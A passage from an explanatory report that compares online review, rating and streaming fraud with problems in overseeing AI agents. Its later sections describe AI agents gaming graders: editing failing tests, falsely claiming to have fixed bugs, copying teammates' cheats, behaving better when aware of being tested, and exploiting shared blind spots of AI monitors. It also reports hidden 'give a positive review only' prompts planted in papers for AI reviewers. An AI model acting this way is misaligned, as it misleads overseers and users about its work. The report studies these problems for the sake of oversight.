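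AI probably matters most on sites that accept reviews from anyone, because writing the text was a large part of the cost there. That cost has fallen from a dollar per review to a fraction of a cent. In the refund market, the writing was already cheap, and a seller who uses AI still has to give away the product for each review.

### The law and the honest paid reviewer

Authorities acted against fake reviews before they had specific rules for them. The FTC brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site in 2019, against a seller of weight-loss supplements on Amazon. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020. Amazon has also sued more than 10,000 moderators of recruiting groups, according to a later revision of *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021). Facebook periodically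 deleted such groups during the earlier study, but new ones soon replaced them.

The FTC's 2024 rule bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and lets the agency seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that hide a payment. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The UK law also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, while the American rule mainly targets the businesses that buy, sell or write them.

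Early enforcement relied on promises and warnings. In June 2025, Amazon settled a CMA investigation under older law by promising to improve its detection and to punish sellers and reviewers, with bans if necessary. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. We can't tell from either step whether fake reviews became less common. Many sellers are also hard to reach. He et al. found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

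Paid reviews are a harder case for these laws when the reviewer believes what they write. Suppose a seller offers to refund a $25 kettle in return for five stars, and a buyer who accepts thinks the kettle is excellent. The American rule still forbids the offer, because it bans paying for reviews that must express a particular opinion.

Buyers who dislike the kettle will probably either lie or stay silent, so the average rating will mislead shoppers even if many of the reviews are sincere. The same happens when a restaurant asks only its happiest customers for reviews.

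If the seller instead pays every buyer regardless of what they write, and each review mentions the payment, disappointed buyers can complain and still get their money. Amazon's Vine program works roughly like this, giving reviewers free products without requiring praise. Such reviews may still be too kind, since people are grateful for gifts and may hope for more. But they contain information that is lost when sellers pay only for five-star reviews. If the seller pays unconditionally but secretly, the review may be accurate, but shoppers can't allow for the reviewer's gratitude. UK law bans such hidden payments, and the FTC can treat them as deceptive.

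### When AI agents vouch for each other's work

An AI agent that approves another agent's code is much like an online reviewer. Even a careful-sounding approval takes almost no effort to write. An overseer could require proof that the agent ran the code, just as Expedia required a booking. That would exclude agents that never looked at the code. But if the agent's operator were paid only for approvals, the agent could still run the code, see it fail and approve it anyway.

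The overseer therefore needs to know who pays the reviewer and whether the payment depends on the verdict. Assigning reviewers at random is safer than letting the code's author choose them. Part of the author's payment could also be withheld until the code has been in use for a while, since the worst reviews on Amazon arrived after the fake-review campaigns had ended.

Records of which agents approve which others' work would also be useful, but the network method will have to change. It worked on Amazon because products whose sellers don't buy reviews rarely share many reviewers. If most companies use the same three or four reviewing agents, projects will share reviewers even when no agent is cheating, so a dense cluster will be very weak evidence of cheating. An overseer could instead check whether a reviewer approves some authors' work much more often than other reviewers of the same work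 do.

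## Fake crowds in recommendation systems and among AI agents

A seller has to give away a product to get a fake review on Amazon, but many rating sites require only an email address, so one person can open a thousand accounts and vote from each. This is called a Sybil attack. Spammers used the same method against PageRank, creating many pages instead of many accounts.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave the method its name. Douceur, of Microsoft Research, was writing about networks of computers that store one another's files. Such a network keeps copies of each file on several machines in case one fails or has a hostile owner. The copies give no protection if one hostile owner poses as all of those machines.

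Douceur showed that a large network cannot realistically prevent one party from posing as many unless a central authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different party. The network could ask every newcomer to solve a puzzle that keeps a computer busy, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as a hundred members. Everyone would also have to solve the puzzle at the same time, or one computer could solve it repeatedly under new names. Existing members could vouch for newcomers, but an attacker who controls enough of the vouching members can admit any number of fakes.

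Checking passports or credit cards would work better, but it drives users away. Most sites therefore accept that some users are fake and try to limit what the fakes can do.

### How planted profiles sway a recommender

Many recommendation programs look for people whose past ratings resemble yours and assume that you will like what they liked. The version that Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked predicts your rating of a film as:

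your average rating + the weighted average, over your neighbors, of (the neighbor's rating of the film − the neighbor's average rating)

Your neighbors are the 20 people who have rated the film and whose tastes are closest to yours, and the closest ones count the most. If you give films 3.5 stars on average and your neighbors rated this one one star above their own averages, the prediction is 4.5.

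An attacker needs accounts whose ratings resemble those of as many people as possible. Lam and Riedl's most effective bots gave five stars to the films they were promoting and rated every other film close to its average, which film sites often publish.

The researchers added these bots to a copy of 7,463 users' ratings of 3,404 films from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and used them to promote 22 films at once. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations included 0.57 of these films on average. Adding 25 bots, about one for every 300 real users, raised the average to seven or eight, and adding 100 raised it to about 11.

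A second program was much harder to manipulate. It predicts your rating of a film from your own ratings of similar films, so a fake account can only influence which films count as similar. The most successful promotion raised the average from 0.24 films to about 0.8. Some attacks backfired, and bots meant to bury the 22 films caused the program to recommend them over three times as often. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) also found that programs based on similar neighbors can be highly vulnerable, while some other types resist manipulation fairly well.

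An owner who tracked only the overall accuracy of the predictions would probably have missed all these attacks, because the average error never rose by more than 0.023 stars. The bots would still have been easy to find, since each had rated every film on the site, but a real attacker would be more careful. In the first program, films with few ratings were the easiest to promote. These include new releases, which studios most want to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested starting new films off with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers, much as TrustRank starts from pages that a person has checked.

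### The influence limiter

A sturdier program reduces the damage but does not guarantee a limit. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that does. Their *influence limiter* keeps a record of how much each rater has helped or harmed the predictions for a particular user. For a user called Alice and a rater called Bob, it works like this:

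1. Bob rates a film that Alice has not rated, and the program calculates how far his rating would move its prediction for her.
2. The limiter shrinks that move so that Bob cannot add more error than his credit covers, even if he is completely wrong.
3. Alice later rates the film, and the program checks whether Bob moved the prediction toward her rating or away from it.
4. Bob gains credit equal to the error he removed or loses credit equal to the error he added.

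Every rater starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the owner wants to withstand and c is the total damage the owner will tolerate. A rater can't spend more credit than it has, so a fake account can never add more than c/n of error beyond what it has removed. Together, n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage.

Suppose the owner wants to limit 1,000 fake accounts to a total of one star of error. Bob starts with a credit of 0.001 stars. His rating would have moved Alice's prediction from 3 stars to 5, but the limiter raises it only to 3.001. Alice then gives the film 5 stars, so Bob has removed 0.001 stars of error and his credit doubles to 0.002. If his credit keeps doubling, he can move a prediction by a full star after ten films.

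A fake account can also build up credit, but only by first improving Alice's recommendations. Resnick and Sami show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

The drawback is that the program almost ignores Bob's first few ratings, even though they were good. To withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the owner would have to start Bob at 0.000001 stars, and Bob would need to rate 20 films instead of ten. The information lost from each honest rater therefore grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. This loss hardly matters for someone who rates 500 films, but it leaves someone who rates five with practically no influence.

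Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender that limits the damage from n fake accounts to a fixed amount must, in the worst case, discard about log n of information from each honest rater. This is because a person with good judgment at first looks just like a lucky random guesser. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

The guarantee also covers only *net* damage, and it counts a one-star error the same on every item. An AI agent that reviews code could earn credit by judging a hundred harmless changes correctly, then use that credit to approve one dangerous change. Its record would balance, even though the dangerous change might do far more harm than the correct reviews did good.

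### What feedback the guarantees need

The influence limiter works only if Alice eventually rates the items herself. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues designed a defense that needs only a good-or-bad verdict on each item she tries. They intended it for sites like Digg, where readers voted for news stories.

In DSybil, every account starts with no trust. If a story's voters have enough combined trust, the program recommends it, and if no story qualifies, the program picks one at random. When a random pick turns out to be good, voters who had no trust receive some, and the program then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. When a recommended story turns out to be bad, the program cuts its voters' trust, for example by half. Nobody gains trust from a good story that already had enough trusted votes, so fake accounts cannot earn trust by voting for stories the program would have recommended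 anyway.

The number of bad recommendations grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake votes per story. It also depends on how many like-minded honest voters it takes to cover most of the good stories, which tends to be few because a small group of enthusiasts casts a large share of the votes. Using a year of data from Digg, Yu, Shi and colleagues estimated that about 12% of recommendations would be bad even with 10 billion fake votes per story, against an average of 1,239 honest ones. If Alice had used the program for a month before the attack, about 4% would be bad.

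This does not contradict Resnick and Sami's proof. DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but only if the number that vote on any one story is limited. A site could enforce that limit by making each account solve a puzzle every week that takes a computer one minute. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. When users are choosing restaurants, for example, the members of each group do nearly as well as if they had known the best set of restaurants from the start. Each user's worst-case loss does not depend on how many users there are. The method also seems to need less feedback than the other two, since its main example is a game in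 which players can barely tell when someone has done them a favor.

Film viewers know whether they enjoyed a film, but someone who accepts code on an AI agent's advice may never learn that it contained a flaw. Without that feedback, the influence limiter and DSybil could not adjust the agent's credit. An overseer could provide some feedback by having experts audit a random sample of the agent's work.

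### Michael Smith's 10,000 listeners

Music services treat plays as evidence of popularity and also pay for them, sharing out part of their revenue each month largely by play count. Suppose a service divides $1 million among 250 million honest plays, paying 0.4 cents for each. A fraudster who adds 10 million fake plays collects about $38,000. A musician with a million honest plays receives $3,846 instead of $4,000 and probably never notices.

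Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a fraud of this kind from 2017 to 2024. He used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). Services would have noticed one song suddenly receiving millions of plays, so Smith used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he listed them under artist names such as "Calvinistic Dust" and "Camel Edible".

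In one month of 2023, the bots played his tracks 80.9 million times, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread over 200,000 tracks, that would be about 13 plays a day each, too few to look suspicious. The accounts should have been easier to spot than the tracks. If 10,000 of them were active all month, each played about 270 tracks a day, or more than 13 hours of music at three minutes per track. They also all played the same unknown artists, much like the shared reviewers that exposed sellers on Amazon.

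Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024. The indictment quoted an email in which he boasted of more than four billion plays and $12 million in royalties, according to Fortune. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

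*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted close to four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His conviction was the first of a streaming fraudster in the US. An industry group told the court that people attempt this fraud because they see little legal risk. Smith's case supports that view, because he kept going for years and lied to services that questioned him about suspicious activity.

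A service could remove most of the profit by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. Smith's 10,000 accounts could then have earned back no more than he paid for them. As with the pricing method for ad clicks, extra plays from those accounts would not have earned him more. The change would not stop someone who used stolen accounts, since other people would be paying the fees.

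### Fans who play one song all night

Suppose 5,000 fans of a singer agree to play her new three-minute song on repeat from ten in the evening until six in the morning. Each fan plays it 160 times, which makes 800,000 plays in one night. Smith's indictment mentioned about 661,000 plays a day.

The 5,000 accounts belong to 5,000 people who really do like the singer, so this is not a Sybil attack. It may still be streaming fraud, which Cooke defines as artificially boosting plays to make a track look more popular than it is or to take money from the royalty pool. If the fans are asleep with the sound off, the plays are manipulation because nobody is listening. Fans enjoying the song at a party are genuinely listening, though a chart based on plays would still make the song seem more widely popular than it is.

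A service cannot tell who was awake, but it can limit how many plays count. If the chart counted at most ten plays per person per day, the fans would add 50,000 plays instead of 800,000. The chart would still reflect that 5,000 people care about the song. The limit would undercount the occasional listener who really does play a song 20 times in a day. Such limits do little against bots, because a fraudster can open more accounts.

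Although the fans are separate people, their plays all follow from one agreement, so the plays aren't independent judgments. AI monitors' judgments can also lack independence, even if the monitors haven't agreed on anything.

### Whether three AI monitors count as three witnesses

An overseer who worries that one AI monitor will miss misconduct may add two more. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of an agent's misconduct. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same act only 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). If their misses are perfectly correlated, the three together still miss 10%, so the extra monitors add nothing.

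Even a small overlap in what the monitors miss greatly raises the combined miss rate. If a tenth of each monitor's misses are acts that fool all three, the combined rate is about 1.1%, more than ten times what it would be if the misses were independent. If half are, it is just over 5%. Adding more monitors with the same weakness would not catch these shared misses, but it could add false alarms. If each of three monitors independently flags 1% of innocent acts and any one flag starts an investigation, the overseer will investigate about 3% of innocent acts.

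These are averages over all misconduct. An agent that had learned which acts fool all three monitors could choose those acts every time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. In one collection of test results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

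More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, since two good models that both answer a wrongly marked question correctly would seem to share an error. But that would hardly explain why a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An overseer who uses monitors from two companies could therefore have two monitors that make the same mistakes, without knowing it.

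The 60% figure does not show how often two monitors would miss the same misconduct, because it counts only questions that both models had already got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer. Its basic form is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% of misconduct would both catch 81% and both miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.5, and they both miss 5.5% instead of 1%. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

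Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This is worrying for oversight, because people are likely to rely on AI monitors most when models become too capable for people to check.

### Judges that favor similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores AI judges give. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that matches its own and reject a right answer that doesn't. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

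Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore does not remove the bias.

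Both studies relied mainly on exam questions and on models that companies have since replaced. They give good reason to doubt that monitors are independent, but an overseer cannot use them to estimate how much misconduct today's monitors would all miss.

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared judgments affect job applicants. In their simulation, up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of the same applicants that they ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real resumes, about 20% got no interview, about as many as if five or six firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the agreement was not all error. But rejection by all 20 firms would be much weaker evidence that an applicant was unsuitable than 20 independent rejections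 would be.

The central authority that Douceur recommended could confirm that three monitors are different models from different companies, but not that they miss different things. To find that out, an overseer has to plant known misconduct and count the acts that all three miss. To be 95% confident that the combined miss rate is below 0.1%, the overseer would need to plant about 3,000 acts and have at least one monitor catch each of them. Even then, a capable agent might think of something harder to detect than anything in the test.

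It probably helps more to give the monitors different evidence. One could read the agent's log, another could run the finished code without seeing the log, and a person could check a random sample of the work. A misleading sentence in the log might fool every model that reads it, but it would not make broken code pass a good test. The agent's teammates are a poor choice for these jobs because cheating can spread between agents that work together.

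## AI agents that cheat their graders

Spammers cheat ranking programs to make money. An AI agent can learn to cheat even if it earns no money and nobody wants it to, because developers train agents to get high scores.

### How training rewards cheating

Developers use *reinforcement learning* to improve a model's programming and other skills. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. A training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a set of tests that run the model's code and compare the results with expected answers, or a grader model that reads the work.

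If a cheat gets full marks, training makes it more common, just as it would a good solution. Suppose honest work on some hard programming problems passes the tests 20% of the time, while code that outputs the expected answers always passes. At first, the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each approach by one plus its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, cheating is multiplied by 2 and honest work by 1.2. After nine rounds, the model cheats in half of its attempts. If honest work passed 90% of the time, reaching that point would take about 90 rounds.

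Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks where honest work usually fails. The profit condition also depends on the alternative to cheating, since its cost c includes whatever the effort could have earned elsewhere. Giving a score of zero to 85% of cheats would be enough to make cheating score lower on average than honest work and die out, although training against a detector can teach a model to hide its cheating.

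Developers also use graders to test finished models. A test does not change the model, but developers compare versions by test score, so a flawed test can lead them to release the version that cheats best.

The closest older counterpart to an AI agent that cheats its grader is a seller who tries many product descriptions on a ranking program and keeps the ones that rank higher. The seller wants to fool the program, while an AI developer usually doesn't want the agent to fool its grader.

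*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. Click fraud has no counterpart to this, because a script written to click ads does not start committing other kinds of fraud.

### A coding agent that alters a failing test

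Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix its shipping calculator and make all the tests pass. One test checks that a $50 order ships free, but the program charges $5 for shipping. The agent changes the test to accept the $5 charge. All the tests now pass, but the program still charges customers for shipping that should be free.

The agent may have made the failing test pass by accident, much as a person can click on an ad by accident. Many projects have a command that replaces the expected test results with the program's current output. Programmers use it after a deliberate change, but an agent might run it as a routine step, with no sign in its log that it noticed the effect on the failing test.

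If the log shows that the agent failed to find the bug and then reasoned that editing the test would be quicker, it knowingly exploited the flaw. A site owner who adds invisible keywords also exploits a flaw knowingly. The evidence that the agent knew is stronger if the shop had told it not to edit tests. But an agent that then reports, "I couldn't fix the bug, so I changed the test," has done little harm, because the shop can undo the change.

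An agent that cheats on the tests and then says it fixed the bug has also misreported its work. It could mislead the shop almost as well by truthfully saying only that all the tests pass. Methbot, an earlier ad fraud operation, similarly used servers that faked mouse movements to make false ad views look real.

Changing the test may also be right. If the shop offers free shipping only above $50, the test was wrong, and an agent that corrects it and explains why has done its job.

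An overseer can detect misreporting by comparing the agent's final message with its changes to the files. Establishing what the agent knew is harder. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the AI risk nonprofit MIRI, cites a finding that in 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. The researcher who reported the finding thought that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

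The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI therefore counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to take a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive. The advertising industry adopted the term "invalid traffic" for much the same reason.

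### How often models cheat

Every model in AISI's analysis of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so the institute suggested that training methods matter a great deal. The true rates are probably higher, since the language model the institute used to look for cheating could have missed some. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in another AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

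Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested the same way. False clicks similarly distort an advertiser's statistics.

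Several tests suggest that newer models cheat less. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with figures from two Anthropic system cards, as reported in *Reward Hacking* and in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The last row comes from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which describes tests by Goodhart Labs.

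| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Going after a forbidden shortcut in very hard cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
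| Trying to get around a warning or restriction | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Cheating on tasks with a tempting shortcut | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that they falsely claimed to have finished work less often than earlier models did. However, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when instructed to and when the harm seemed low. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that also found much less cheating by OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models.

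These percentages do not measure how often models cheat in ordinary use, because most of the tests were designed to make cheating tempting. The percentages also depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of Goodhart Labs' runs, but in none of the 84 cases described below in which it saw a teammate's cheat.

Some of the improvement may also disappear outside tests. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's cheating on the benchmark at first looked like grading errors, because the model had falsely described the numbers in its own code. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

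cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The older counterpart is cloaking, although a cloaking site has an owner who chose to treat the inspector differently. METR warned that if future models show much less misconduct, it might become more concerned, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

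### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions for each before running it.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Honest agents therefore either failed the faulty test or reported it.

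When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put such agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison could be misleading, because some problems may by themselves have led more of the team to cheat. In later experiments, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in the record and changed one detail at a time. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

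Telling GPT-5.6 Luna agents how the grader worked was enough to make many of them cheat. The teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

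Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. They can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

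The cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while agents without one cheated 2% of the time.

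Vaid separately tested whether agents cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Seeing teammates fail therefore explains some of the cheating, but probably not most of it. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat does not always spread.

Not all models copy the cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

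Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14 of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs cheated despite instructions not to, and that false proofs spread through a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating. In another incident in 2026, the agents that picked up cheating from others may already have been looking for ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

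Spammers also copied one another's methods, but they did so for profit, so a spammer who saw Google remove a site had a reason to avoid what that site had done. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after reading that its author had been penalized. The agents had nothing of their own to lose, so publicizing a penalty, which might deter a human fraudster, mostly made other agents aware of the method. Nothing in the older cases closely resembles this.

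### Empty answers that score well

Grader models can also give high scores to answers with no content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that returned the same prepared text whatever the question. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. The program's length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, because its text confused the grader about what it was comparing.

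*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some graders would mark an answer correct even if it consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers nearly eliminated this mistake by training a grader on examples of these empty openings labeled as wrong. This fix covers the openings they knew about, but a model in training could still find others that fool the grader.

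These are modern versions of keyword stuffing. Good solutions often begin with a promise to work step by step, just as pages about mortgages often contain the word "mortgage", but it is easy to write the promise without a good solution, or the word without any information about mortgages.

Length is a similar proxy signal, and OpenAI now corrects for it on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 with an average of 2,285 characters, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 56.9 with 1,760. Afterward, Astra led by 58.3 to 57.0. The adjustment removes most of the reward for padding, but it also penalizes answers that need to be long.

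### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers also have an incentive to sway grader models, because some scientists use AI to help review papers. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions to AI models in 17 research papers that had not yet been formally published. The instructions, such as "give a positive review only", were in white text or tiny print.

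Hidden text meant to sway an AI reviewer works almost exactly like the invisible keywords on early spam pages. A journal could counter it by giving the model only the text that a human reader can see. Authors could still use visible text to flatter the model, as sellers do with shopping agents.

One professor told Nikkei that hidden prompts were a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI where a conference forbids it. That defense could justify a hidden instruction to include an odd phrase in the review, which would expose the reviewer without helping the paper, but it doesn't justify asking for praise. The organizers of ICML, a major machine learning conference, called hidden prompts scientific misconduct if they are meant to get a favorable review.

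### Judging research proposals

A grader can also be unreliable when nobody is trying to fool it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

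The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60% agreement, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

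Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on these judgments, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models reliably. The labels are also researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work.

Models may also be too generous when they grade. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared their verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but recognized only 5.4% of the weak ones. A harsher prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. The three students who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were also too trusting.

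An agent can cheat a grader with weak judgment without breaking any rule. If a grader model cannot tell good research proposals from bad ones, an agent trained on its scores may learn to write proposals that score well regardless of their quality. Buyers who try a bad product eventually bring its reviews down, but a developer may not find out for years that a high-scoring proposal was poor.

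## Why detectors lose accuracy once cheats adapt

Developers test a detector on past fraud. Most of the people who committed that fraud were not trying to evade that detector, because it did not exist yet. Once it is running, they have a reason to find out what it catches and do something else. High accuracy on past fraud is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on new fraud.

Detectors lose accuracy as fraudsters change their methods to get past them. Sales forecasts also become less accurate as shoppers' tastes change, though shoppers aren't trying to spoil the forecast. Retraining on recent data helps in both cases, but fraudsters can then look for ways around the retrained detector.

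### A spam filter that stopped working

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the problem as a game between an email filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word points according to how much more common it is in spam than in honest mail, so words typical of honest mail have negative points. It blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The spammer knows the points and looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total down to the threshold, but makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

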